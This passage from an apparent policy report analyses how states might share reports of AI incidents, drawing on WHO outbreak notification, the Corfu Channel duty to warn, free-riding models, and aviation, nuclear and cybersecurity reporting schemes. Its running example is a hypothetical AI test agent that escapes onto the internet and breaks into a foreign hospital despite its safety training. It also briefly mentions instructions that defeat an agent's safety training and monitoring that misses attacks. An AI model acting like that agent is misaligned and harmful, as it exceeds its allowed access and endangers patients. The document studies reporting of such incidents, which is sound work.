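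Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the work to 347 outbreaks. They took the outbreaks from the WHO's public notices, then searched three informal reporting systems and other sources for four dates. Measured from the first symptoms or hospital visit, the median delays were:

| Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|
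| Someone discovers the outbreak | 20 days |
| The outbreak becomes public | 32 days |
| A laboratory confirms the disease | 36 days |
| The WHO publishes a notice | 49 days |

Delays were longest in Africa, at 27 days to discovery and 43 days to public communication, and much shorter in the Western Pacific, at 5 and 19 days.

Kluberg and colleagues also compared outbreaks before and after the revised Regulations took effect in June 2007. Afterwards, the rate at which undiscovered outbreaks came to light was 84% higher. (The paper calls this an 84% reduction in delay, which is not what the statistic measures.) The equivalent rate for public communication rose by 18%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This is disappointing, because a duty to notify should affect communication more than discovery. The improvement in discovery can't be clearly attributed to the Regulations either.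 When the researchers split the data at other dates, the largest difference appeared in 2005, two years before the rules took effect. Possible explanations include SARS, the spread of the internet, better disease-tracking tools and early compliance by governments that knew the rules were coming.

The data have two larger weaknesses for this purpose. An outbreak counts as public once a journalist or local doctor has described it, so the figures don't show when a government chose to tell anyone. The sample also contains only outbreaks that the WHO eventually published, so it omits any that a government hid successfully. Before the reform, the WHO could not publish an outbreak without the government's confirmation.

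Other studies separate detection from notification more carefully. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 and finds that time to detection fell while time to notification rose. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* examines 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Among outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease, the median time to detection was 16 days, but local staff typically notified the responsible authorities on the day they detected the outbreak. Those authorities were inside the country, so the result is little evidence of a government's willingness to warn other countries.

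Information can also stall before it reaches the national government. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* asked field epidemiologists what hinders reporting below the national level. Their answers included staff shortages, weak laboratories, and political and bureaucratic obstacles. A duty on national governments does not bind a district official who is reluctant to pass on bad news.

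### Whether states delay on purpose

In *Concealing Disease*, the political scientist Catherine Worsnop tried to separate governments' inability to report outbreaks from their unwillingness, and found that both cause delays. The policy conclusion is that better laboratories and surveillance may not be enough, and that governments also need relief from the economic and political damage of reporting. The evidence is observational. Governments do not publish their decisions to conceal, so researchers have to infer them from the circumstances in which reports arrive late. Countries with more to fear from trade and travel barriers may also differ from others in ways that slow reporting. The study is therefore stronger evidence that unwillingness delays reports than of how long those delays are.

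A related study, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks … associated with country transparency?*, measures the interval between an informal report of an outbreak and the WHO's official one. This interval reflects willingness to report more directly than the time since the first symptoms, though slow laboratories can also lengthen it. The interval was associated with a country's civil liberties and level of development. But the study had development data for only one year and could not account for differences in communications infrastructure, so the association may not be causal.

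Ge tests a more specific idea, that the WHO's new power to publish without consent made concealment less attractive. In Ge's model, a severe outbreak costs a country 1 if nobody else learns of it. As in Malani and Laxminarayan's model, news of the outbreak brings both aid and bans. Countries with close political and economic ties to the affected state send more aid and impose weaker bans, because its troubles disrupt them too. Illustrative values that fit Ge's equations give:

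| | Isolated state | Well-connected state |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averted by aid | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Loss from bans | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total loss if the news gets out | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Total loss if it stays secret | 1 | 1 |

The well-connected state reports under either rule. The isolated state stays silent if the WHO cannot publish on its own authority. Once the WHO can, concealment no longer avoids the bans, so the isolated state might as well report. It then loses 1.2, which is more than it lost before the reform.

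To test this, Ge counted the WHO's outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, and measured each country's isolation by how far its UN votes differed from those of the United States. After the reform, notices for isolated countries rose relative to those for countries closer to the United States. There was no such relative rise for countries isolated from China or Russia. Each extra point of distance from the United States went with about 8% more notices after the reform in the simplest version of the analysis, and about 38% more in the version with the most controls.

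That spread suggests that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. More notices need not mean more cooperation, because the WHO could now post them without governments' help, but the result held when Ge removed the notices that gave no sign of government cooperation. The effect of the reform is harder to separate from that of SARS. Ge dates the change to 2005, before the Regulations took legal effect, partly because the WHO's conduct during SARS had already shown governments that it might override them. The study therefore supports the view that a credible threat of exposure changes behaviour, but it cannot show that the treaty text made the threat credible. It also counts notices without measuring how early they arrived.

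For AI incidents, this mechanism needs an outside body that can detect them independently. The WHO scans news in several languages for signs of outbreaks, and Sweden had radiation monitors. Foreign governments have no comparable way to learn from a distance what an AI company's logs record.

### The legal root of a duty to warn

The oldest authority for a general duty to warn is the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, although nobody had proved that Albania laid the mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield because it kept a close watch on the strait. Albania should therefore have notified shipping and warned the approaching warships, and its lookouts had almost two hours to warn them.

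The court derived this duty from "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The duty therefore depends on what the state knew, which will often be the hardest thing to prove. The court eased this problem a little by letting Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania alone controlled the territory. A state whose company holds all the logs has a similar advantage over its neighbours in access to evidence.

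The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote a more detailed version in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 17 requires a state to notify others likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay", by the fastest means it has, and to give them all relevant available information. Article 12 requires the states concerned to exchange information that helps to prevent or minimise harm from a hazardous activity while it continues. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets.

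The articles are not a treaty, though parts of them restate duties that courts treat as binding. They cover only activities that risk significant harm through their "physical consequences". An explosion at a chemical plant qualifies, but an AI agent's break-in at a foreign hospital is much less certain to, even if patients suffer, because the harm travels through a computer network. *Corfu Channel* has no such restriction, so state B has a better argument under that case that state A had to warn it, although the case concerned mines in Albanian waters, which differ greatly from a misdirected software agent.

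Neither text contains a comparable duty to share lessons. Albania had to warn ships about the mines, but nothing in the judgment suggests that it had to explain how they got there. The exchange of information under Article 12 comes closest, but it is limited to the states concerned with one hazardous activity and would not oblige a government to tell the rest of the world about a design flaw that others might repeat. States have accepted such duties only in agreements for particular fields, such as those behind nuclear operating-experience reports.

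The difference makes sense if the duty to warn rests on the rights of a particular victim. Silence about a minefield lets identifiable ships sail into it, whereas a state that withholds its accident investigation leaves everyone slightly less safe, and no particular country can easily show that it was harmed.

### Attempts to repay states that report

Since COVID-19, governments have tried to add benefits to these duties. Amendments to the Health Regulations took effect in September 2025, except in states that rejected them, including the United States. They give the WHO a larger role in helping countries obtain vaccines and other health products, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries' health systems. This could make reporting less daunting for a government that fears facing an outbreak alone. But countries get no payment for reporting promptly, and no compensation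 if others impose bans.

The Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted on 20 May 2025 at the WHO's annual assembly, goes further. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that. An annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing is meant to set out the details, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished. Negotiators missed their original target of May 2026. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

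The negotiators disagree about much the same bargain that failed over Omicron. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that many countries, especially developed ones, want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union worries that a country might otherwise stay silent on the grounds that the pathogen posed no active risk. Other countries want to assess the risk themselves first, since a new virus in a remote animal population may threaten nobody. The negotiators have not agreed whether sharing will be a legal obligation. A delegate from a developing country said it could not accept one while richer countries refused to share benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. That position is easy to understand after what happened in 2021, though Ramakrishnan writes for Third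 World Network, a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

If benefits arrive only once there is a pandemic, a country whose early report stops an outbreak gets nothing, although that is the report most worth rewarding. A country whose warning came too late to prevent a pandemic would have no special claim to the vaccines either, because the WHO would distribute them according to risk and need. The scheme may well be fairer than what happened during COVID-19, but it is a weak incentive for containment reporting unless the annex adds benefits that begin when a country reports.

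## Why a learning report is a public good, and when states free-ride

The hospital's first-day notice matters a great deal to one reader, while state A's later report on the causes of the break-in helps many readers a little. Suppose that ten states, including state A, have companies that test AI agents, and that the report is worth 2 to each state because it helps those companies avoid the same failure. Investigating the incident and publishing the results costs state A 10. These numbers are again illustrative and use the same units as those for the containment report.

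Together the ten states would gain 20 from a report that costs 10, so the group would be better off by 10 if state A wrote it. But state A receives only 2 of the 20, so it would lose 8 by writing the report. If it considers only its own interests, it will write nothing, and any of the other nine would do the same in its place.

### How much investigation is enough

The economist Paul Samuelson is usually credited with introducing the theory of public goods to modern economics (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*). Under Samuelson's condition, a group should supply more of a public good until the extra benefit, added up over all its members, equals the extra cost. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis where taxes do not distort people's choices.

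The condition matters because an investigation can be more or less thorough. Suppose now that publishing is free and each week of investigation costs 1, but each week teaches less than the one before:

| Week | Worth to each state | Worth to all ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 |

State A's own benefit from the investigation exceeds its cost only in the first week, so it stops there. The ten states together would want the investigation to last four weeks. In the first week, the company might find the open route to the internet and close it. It could take the other three to work out why the agent's safety training had no effect, which may be what other companies most need to know.

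If a hundred states could use the report, a fifth week would be worth 8 to them, but state A would still stop after one week. Varian proves a general version of this in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. When a group's members are identical and their efforts add up, the best total effort rises as the group grows, but the total that self-interested members supply stays the same.

### Collecting payment from nine states

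In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to fail to obtain collective goods where small groups may succeed. Each member of a large group usually gets a smaller share of the benefit, so it is less likely that any member gains enough to justify providing the good alone. Agreements are also harder to organise in a large group.

The ten-state case supports only part of this argument. An eleventh reader does not reduce what the report is worth to state A. Oliver, in *Paradox of group size*, objects that larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute them. The eleventh state might run so many AI agents that the report is worth 15 to it, and it would then gain even if it alone paid state A's 8.

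Olson's point about organising is harder to answer. State A needs 8 to break even, or about 0.89 from each of the other nine states, for a report worth 2 to each of them. If one refuses, the remaining eight can still cover the 8 by paying 1 each, and they would do better to pay the extra 0.11 than to lose the report. Each of the nine can work this out, so each would like to be the one that refuses. The deal can survive four refusals, because the remaining five states could pay 1.6 each. After a fifth, the last four would have to pay 2 each and would gain nothing.

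Charging each state according to how much it values the report does not solve free-riding. Samuelson saw that people gain by misstating how much they value a public good if their answers determine their tax bills, and governments have the same incentive.

State B cannot free-ride on the first-day notice, because no other state will give anything in return for it. Only two governments need to agree to a bargain over that notice.

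### Reciprocity among ten states

States might also publish reports so that others will do the same. Let each of the ten states have an incident with probability 0.1 in each period, as in the two-state game. They all publish until one withholds a report, after which nobody publishes again. In an average period, a state gains 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2 from all the reports, including its own, and spends 0.1 × 10 = 1 on its own. Cooperation is therefore worth 1 per period, while withholding a report saves 8. A state will publish if

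> δ/(1−δ) × 0.1 × (10 × 2 − 10) ≥ 8

This requires a discount factor, δ, of at least 0.889, compared with 0.714 for the containment report. But that comparison depends heavily on the disclosure cost:

| Report | Saved by withholding it | Value of cooperation per period | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, disclosure cost 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.714 |
| Learning, ten states | 8 | 1 | 0.889 |
| Containment, disclosure cost 30 | 30 | 2 | 0.938 |

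Containment reports are easier to sustain than learning reports until their disclosure cost passes about 22. If a first-day notice led state B to ban the company's products, the disclosure cost to state A might be 30, and learning reports would then be easier to sustain. The kind of report is therefore not enough to predict whether a state will send it.

The threshold of 0.889 may be too optimistic, because the punishment is hard to believe. If state B stops warning state A, it gives up only its relationship with the state that let it down, but if nine states stop publishing because the tenth withheld a report, they also punish one another, and each gives up 1 per period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* argues that this is true of groups in general, since contributors cannot refuse to cooperate without harming their own interests.

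A larger group makes this worse. With twenty states, cooperation would be worth 3 per period and the threshold would fall to 0.727, but only if the other nineteen governments would notice one missing report and abandon a valuable exchange over it. With ten states that detect only half of withheld reports, δ must be at least 0.941.

### Borrowing leverage from trade

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) use a similar contrast to explain why states find it easier to cooperate on trade than on global public goods. Trade is bilateral, so a country can answer one partner's tariff with a tariff of its own. They ask whether states could use tariffs against those that do not contribute to a public good.

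Suppose each of the ten states has one report to publish, at a net loss of 8, and a member of the agreement and an outsider each lose 2 in a tariff war with each other. If seven of the other nine states have joined, a state that stays out loses 14 in tariff wars. If it joins, it loses 8 on its report and 4 in tariff wars with the two remaining outsiders, a total of 12, so it does better to join. If only six have joined, it loses 12 by staying out and 14 by joining, so it does better to stay out. Universal membership and no membership are therefore both stable, and the difficulty is getting from no membership to universal membership.

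In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiments, groups linked the two issues more often when a single player's vote could impose the link on everyone, but they coordinated more successfully and did better overall when linking required a majority. Governments are unlikely to start a tariff war over a missing accident report. The penalty should still fall on the state that failed to contribute, and withholding the other members' reports is a much milder way to impose it.

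### Limiting access to contributors

If members share their reports only with states that publish their own, the reports become a club good. The other nine can expel a state that withholds a report and continue sharing without it. The expelled state still loses 1 per period, so the threshold remains 0.889. But each of the others now loses only 0.2 per period from the punishment, the average value of the expelled state's reports, instead of 1. This makes the threat much more believable.

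Excluding a state from the club wastes some of the value of each report, because that state could have used it to gain 2 without making anyone else worse off. The states most likely to be outside are those with few AI companies, which have little to report but may still run many AI systems. A club could admit them if they promise to report any incidents they do have, but it would then have to distinguish an honest member with no incidents from one that conceals them.

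Lessons are also hard to keep within a club. An engineer can repeat a short one, such as "Give the agent a fixed list of permitted addresses", at a conference, and the club can't take it back once a competitor has heard it. Detailed logs and searchable collections of reports are easier to restrict. Aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity all have schemes that limit access to members or trusted recipients, so exclusion is at least practical.

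### One investigation or many

So far, state A has either written a report or not. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that free-riding also depends on how individual contributions combine. Varian illustrates his three cases with a city's defences. If the defence depends on the total strength of one wall, everyone's work adds up. If attackers will come over the lowest point, the weakest section decides the outcome. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the best builder's work is enough. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) uses the same three cases to classify global public goods, under slightly different names:

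| Hirshleifer | Barrett | What decides the result | Example in incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Aggregate efforts | Everyone's combined contribution | Pooling reports to find a rare failure mode |
| Best shot | Single best efforts | The largest contribution | Investigating one incident thoroughly |
| Weakest link | Weakest links | The smallest contribution | Getting every state to apply the remedy |

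The hospital break-in is close to a best-shot case, since once one good investigation has explained it, a second adds little. In theory, free-riding should be worst in such cases, because each state can wait for another to investigate. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this prediction, finding the most free-riding in best-shot games and the least in weakest-link games. However, people in a laboratory face none of the domestic politics that governments do.

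Incident investigations differ from the usual best-shot case because only state A can access the company's logs and staff. State A therefore has no reason to wait for another state to investigate, but no other state can step in if state A refuses.

A best-shot good needs only one state that gains more than it spends. If State A is home to most of the companies that test agents, the lesson could be worth 12 to it instead of 2, and it would investigate even if no other state contributed. But it could then share the findings only with its own companies, so other states might not learn the lesson.

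Rare failures are different, because a single investigation may not reveal a pattern. Suppose a failure mode causes an average of 0.3 incidents per state per year, at random, and investigators recognise it only when they see at least two in the same year. A state that looks only at its own incidents has about a 4% chance of recognising it in a given year. Ten states that pool their reports have an 80% chance.

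This is a strong argument for pooling, but each state is still tempted to leave the work to others, because if one state stops reporting and keeps reading the others' reports, the chance falls only from 80% to 75%. If five states do this, it falls to 44%. Pooling also requires common definitions, which existing reporting frameworks lack.

The weakest-link model applies more to using reports than to writing them. If nine states make their companies restrict what test agents can reach and the tenth does not, an agent from the tenth can still break into a hospital anywhere. Varian finds that in this case the member with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how safe the whole system is. Publishing the lesson is therefore not enough, because the state that most needs to act on it may have the least incentive to do so.

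Real cases often fall between these types. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational Public Goods*, analyse "better-shot" goods, to which efforts below the best still contribute, and "weaker-link" goods, to which efforts above the minimum still contribute. Incident investigations are probably better-shot goods, because a shorter report from another state that had a similar break-in could still show whether state A's explanation was right.

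### When the author learns anyway

The ten-state example treats investigating and publishing as one decision, but they are separate, and a state that has had an incident will often investigate for its own benefit. If the investigation takes only 1 of the 10 units, state A will carry it out for a lesson worth 2. Publishing then takes the other 9 and teaches state A nothing new. State A will therefore investigate whatever other states do, but it still has an incentive to free-ride by not publishing, and the discount factor needed for cooperation rises slightly, to 0.909.

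Free-riding is much easier to overcome when most of the expense is in the investigation and the reporting state needs the findings anyway. If publishing costs only 1, the other nine states can cover it by contributing about 0.11 each. For incidents that states already investigate, it makes sense to focus on making publication cheaper, for example by protecting companies from some of the legal consequences of what they disclose.

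A report can harm whoever publishes it, even when publishing is free. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two companies that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. Sharing has no direct cost, and each company sees how much the other shares before deciding what to spend.

In the simplest version of the model, a partner's shared spending works as a substitute for a company's own. Suppose that each company would spend 10 alone, and that a company which shares passes on half the benefit of what it spends:

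| | Company 1 spends | Company 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |
| Both share | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Only company 2 shares | 5 | 10 |

Both companies are equally secure in all three rows, so sharing saves each of them a third of its spending. But company 1 can save more by keeping its own knowledge secret, because company 2 then has to spend 10 and company 1 benefits from half of that. Company 2 loses nothing by keeping its knowledge secret too, and then each spends 10 again. Gordon and colleagues prove that companies that are free to choose share nothing, although both would be better off under an enforced sharing rule.

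Even when sharing is enforced, each company ignores how its security spending benefits the other, so together they spend too little. In one of the paper's examples, sharing makes a breach slightly more likely because the company cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56. The company still gains, because it saves more on security than it loses in expected damage.

States could behave similarly. If state A publishes everything it learns, other governments might close their own investigation teams, and state A would have fewer reports to learn from. If most incidents happen in state A, this should matter little to it, because it would learn little from the others anyway. It matters more among several states with comparable AI industries.

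Gordon and colleagues propose charging each company for its partner's losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that each has a reason to prevent them. That works only if somebody can measure the losses and collect the money, and no international body could easily charge state A for an incident in state C.

The evidence Gordon and colleagues cite is thin but fits their model. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified one of the industry centres set up to share this information. Free-riding could explain this, but so could embarrassment. A belief that sharing is useless seems less likely, at least for AI today. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere. The experts ranked improving information and incident sharing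 second among AI security priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

### Competitors that share willingly

Gordon and colleagues leave out competition. They assume that a company neither gains nor loses when its partner suffers a breach.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, model sharing between competitors and reach a more hopeful result. Two companies that sell similar products choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A company that shares risks a leak that would drive away some of its customers. But sharing also makes customers more confident in its competitor's product, so the competitor can raise its price. The first company then has less need to keep its own price low.

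Under these conditions both companies share some information without any outside incentive. They share more when their products are closer substitutes, because they gain more when price competition eases. Larger companies also share more, and a company that commits to sharing first encourages the other to follow. Even so, they share less than would be best for society, because neither counts the full benefit to its competitor and to customers.

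Gal-Or and Ghose's result that companies share some information but not all of it depends on their assumption that a little sharing brings more benefit than harm and complete sharing brings more harm than benefit. If sharing reduces demand for the competitor's product instead of increasing it, the companies share nothing. Sharing also becomes less attractive if it lowers the competitor's cost of producing each unit, because the competitor can then cut its prices.

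The two models differ mainly in what a competitor does with the information. In Gordon and colleagues' model, the competitor spends less on security. In Gal-Or and Ghose's, it becomes a more trusted seller in a market where trust helps everyone. States that export AI systems may be in a similar position to Gal-Or and Ghose's sellers. If a serious accident in one country would make buyers everywhere wary of AI agents, exporters share an interest in preventing such accidents. That gives commercial rivals a good reason to exchange lessons, but gives military rivals little reason to, because they have no customers to reassure.

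### When a rival gains from the report

States that compete for power may care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. A report on the hospital break-in might reveal how the company trains its agents or which attacks its monitoring software misses. Suppose that one of the nine readers is a rival, and that state A values the lead it would lose at 12. Publishing then leaves state A 20 worse off instead of 8. The eight other readers gain only 16 between them, so they would not compensate state A enough to make publishing worthwhile.

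State A would refuse to publish the report even if others covered every expense of the investigation, because it would be harmed if its rival read it. It is therefore not free-riding, since a free-rider would welcome publication as long as someone else paid. A subsidy or a promise of reciprocity designed for free-riders could fail to change state A's decision, and critics who accuse it of shirking would have misunderstood its reason.

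The safety lessons in a learning report can be a public good even when the capability details are not. If the rival's companies learn to keep their test agents off the open internet, state A loses nothing, and its own hospitals are safer. If they learn how to build a more capable agent, their gain comes partly at state A's expense. A government can try to publish the safety lessons and withhold the capability details, but it also has an incentive to label embarrassing facts secret, and outsiders will struggle to tell which kind of information it has removed.

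How much a shortened report loses depends on the failure. State A can recommend a fixed list of permitted addresses and a faster monitor without revealing much. It would be much harder to explain how a set of instructions defeated an agent's safety training without telling a rival or a criminal how to repeat it.

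## How aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity get lessons shared

Airlines, reactor operators and banks also have reasons to keep quiet about their failures. Their industries exchange lessons across borders anyway, though some do it far more reliably than others.

### Accident investigation under Annex 13

The best-established duty to publish lessons concerns aircraft accidents. It comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains the annex. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001) defines the sole objective of an investigation as preventing accidents and incidents, not apportioning blame or liability. The current edition (2024) keeps that objective.

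The state where an air accident happens must investigate it. The states that registered the aircraft, host its operator, and oversee its designer and manufacturer may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and see all the relevant evidence. Any other state must supply relevant information on request. If these rules covered the hospital break-in, state B would lead the investigation and state A would have to provide the company's logs. The comparison slightly overstates state B's access to evidence, because air accident investigators usually have the wreckage in their own territory, while state B would have only the hospital's servers.

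Annex 13 is a form of staged reporting:

- a notification to the states concerned "with a minimum of delay", even if details are missing
- a preliminary report within 30 days, which the investigating state may keep confidential, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*
- a public final report as soon as possible, with a target of 12 months
- an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident if the final report is late

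If investigators think preventive action is needed promptly, they must recommend it to their own and foreign authorities without waiting for the final report. A state that receives a recommendation must tell them what it is doing in response or why it will not act.

Investigators may not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or medical details for other purposes, such as a lawsuit, unless the country's judicial authorities decide that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. The 2001 edition of ICAO's Annex 13 only recommended keeping safety investigations separate from proceedings about blame. ICAO's *Independence of the Investigation* (2008) proposed making the separation binding, which ICAO later did.

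### How many final reports states publish

Compliance is worse than aviation's reputation suggests. IATA (2023), the airlines' trade association, found that only 96 of 214 investigations from 2018 to 2022, or 45%, met the requirements. States published 31 reports within a year of the accident and another 58 between one and three years after it.

A 2024 paper for an ICAO conference found that fewer than 49% of accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. A year later, *Driving Safety*, a joint paper by IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, which represent airlines, manufacturers and pilots, put the figure at 57% for the same years. Much of that rise probably comes from reports that were published late. In the latest count, 63% of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023 had final reports. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) describes these reports as completed in line with Annex 13, but IFALPA's *Infographic*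 (2026) describes them only as completed, so the share that met the deadlines may be lower.

Free-riding is a poor explanation for these gaps. IATA and its co-authors blame a lack of money and expertise, and investigators having to answer to the ministry or aviation authority they may need to criticise. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, adds that states often restrict disclosure when an accident involves a conflict zone or a suspected hostile act. Searle thinks many states have lost the capacity to investigate because accidents are so rare. There was one accident per 760,000 flights in 2025, compared with one per 268,703 in 2005.

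In March 2026 ICAO approved guidance that encourages states with a conflict of interest to delegate an investigation or invite foreign observers. It will apply from November 2028. This should help a government that lacks investigators or wants its findings to be believed, but one that wants to suppress an investigation can do neither.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Near misses are much more common than accidents, but the people who know about them often have a reason to hide them. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way into Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the airline shared the lesson only with its own staff. AOPA, an association of US pilots, says instead that United reported the incident but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know what to do with the information. Either way,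 the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later a TWA crew also descended too early and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA still pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA (2021) describes its own role as that of an "independent honest-broker".

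Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send in reports. Two analysts screen each one within five working days, and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove all identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original. Some of the anonymous reports go into a public database.

The proof of submission is valuable because the FAA will not fine reporters or suspend their licences if:

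- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years
- they filed the report within ten days

A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore benefits from reporting it, even if nobody else learns anything. This deals with free-riding as well as fear, because the reporter benefits personally from providing a public good.

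By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports, 106,087 of them that year. It had also sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. A system designed for learning can therefore also produce warnings about specific hazards, although NASA cannot make anyone act on them.

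Two million reports show that many people are willing to use the system, but not what share of incidents it captures. Coverage is rarely estimated, but Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Coverage of pilots' own errors is probably lower, since those are more embarrassing to report.

### Regulation 376/2014

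Since November 2015, European Union Regulation 376/2014 has required aviation staff to report listed safety events within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the event reveals a safety risk, the employer must submit preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months.

National authorities add the reports to a shared European database, so Spanish regulators can read about an event in Poland without asking for it. Airlines, manufacturers and other interested parties can request information, but the general public has much less access.

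The regulation also protects the people who report. National databases must leave out personal details. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, and governments may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only because of a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law also takes precedence over it, so an air traffic controller in a country with aggressive prosecutors may still hesitate to report.

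### Nuclear operating experience

The nuclear industry shares lessons through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). It began as a trial in 1980, according to the OECD. Each country appoints a coordinator, who decides which events would interest other countries and submits a report on the causes, corrective actions and lessons. For time-sensitive matters, the coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month.

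Only authorised users can read reports in the Incident Reporting System (IRS) for nuclear power plants. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) argues that this restriction makes countries more open with one another. Restricted access makes the IRS a club good, though members do not have to submit a set number of reports to keep their access.

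IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* lists 37 participating countries in 2022, nearly every country with nuclear power. They submit fairly few reports. The number fell from a peak of 231 in 1985 to 77 in 2018, or roughly one for every six of the about 450 reactors then working worldwide. Fewer events may have deserved a report, or countries may have made less effort, and NEA and IAEA warn against treating the number as a measure of safety. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, an older textbook, says countries' contributions are often out of proportion to their number of plants and attributes this to local organisational problems. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* describes a 2025 meeting that had participants from 23 countries and more than 20 presentations on recent events.

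Sharing has not stopped failures from recurring, which is another example of the weakest-link problem. Between 2015 and 2017, countries reported events similar to ones already in the database, and the NEA and IAEA concluded that operators had not always applied the earlier lessons effectively.

A separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, obliges its parties to share important operating experience and to review one another's safety arrangements. Before the latest review, in April 2026, 13 of the 98 parties submitted no national report and 33 asked no written questions, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026). None of the 13 operates a nuclear power plant, so they had little to teach or learn, and their missing reports are not a sign of widespread free-riding.

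### Cybersecurity sharing centres

In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Banks founded one the following year, and electricity, health care and other industries now have them too. Members send descriptions of attacks and defences to the centre, whose staff pass them on, often without the contributor's name. Many centres let the sender choose a colour label that sets who may read a message, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

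Much of the information that cybersecurity information-sharing centres circulate, such as the internet addresses an attacker is using today, helps with containment. Full accounts of how a company let the attacker in are harder to obtain. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tried to make companies less afraid to share by protecting them from some of the lawsuits, antitrust claims and public records requests that might follow.

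The legal protection was not enough to sustain participation in the US government's automated sharing service. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators passing through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major federal contributor had stopped sharing. The ISACs rarely publish how many of their members contribute and how many only read.

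The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, deals with free-riding more directly by requiring each member to contribute a minimum amount of threat intelligence. The requirement works because members encounter new malware constantly, so a company with nothing to share is probably not trying. The same rule would work poorly for serious AI incidents, since a government could honestly have none to report for a year.

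Attackers can also use what they learn from a security report, a danger that rarely arises when a pilot reports misreading an approach chart. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts about reporting attacks on AI agents. Some warned that the reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself.

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | What it protects | Who may read the reports | Participation |
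|---|---|---|---|---|
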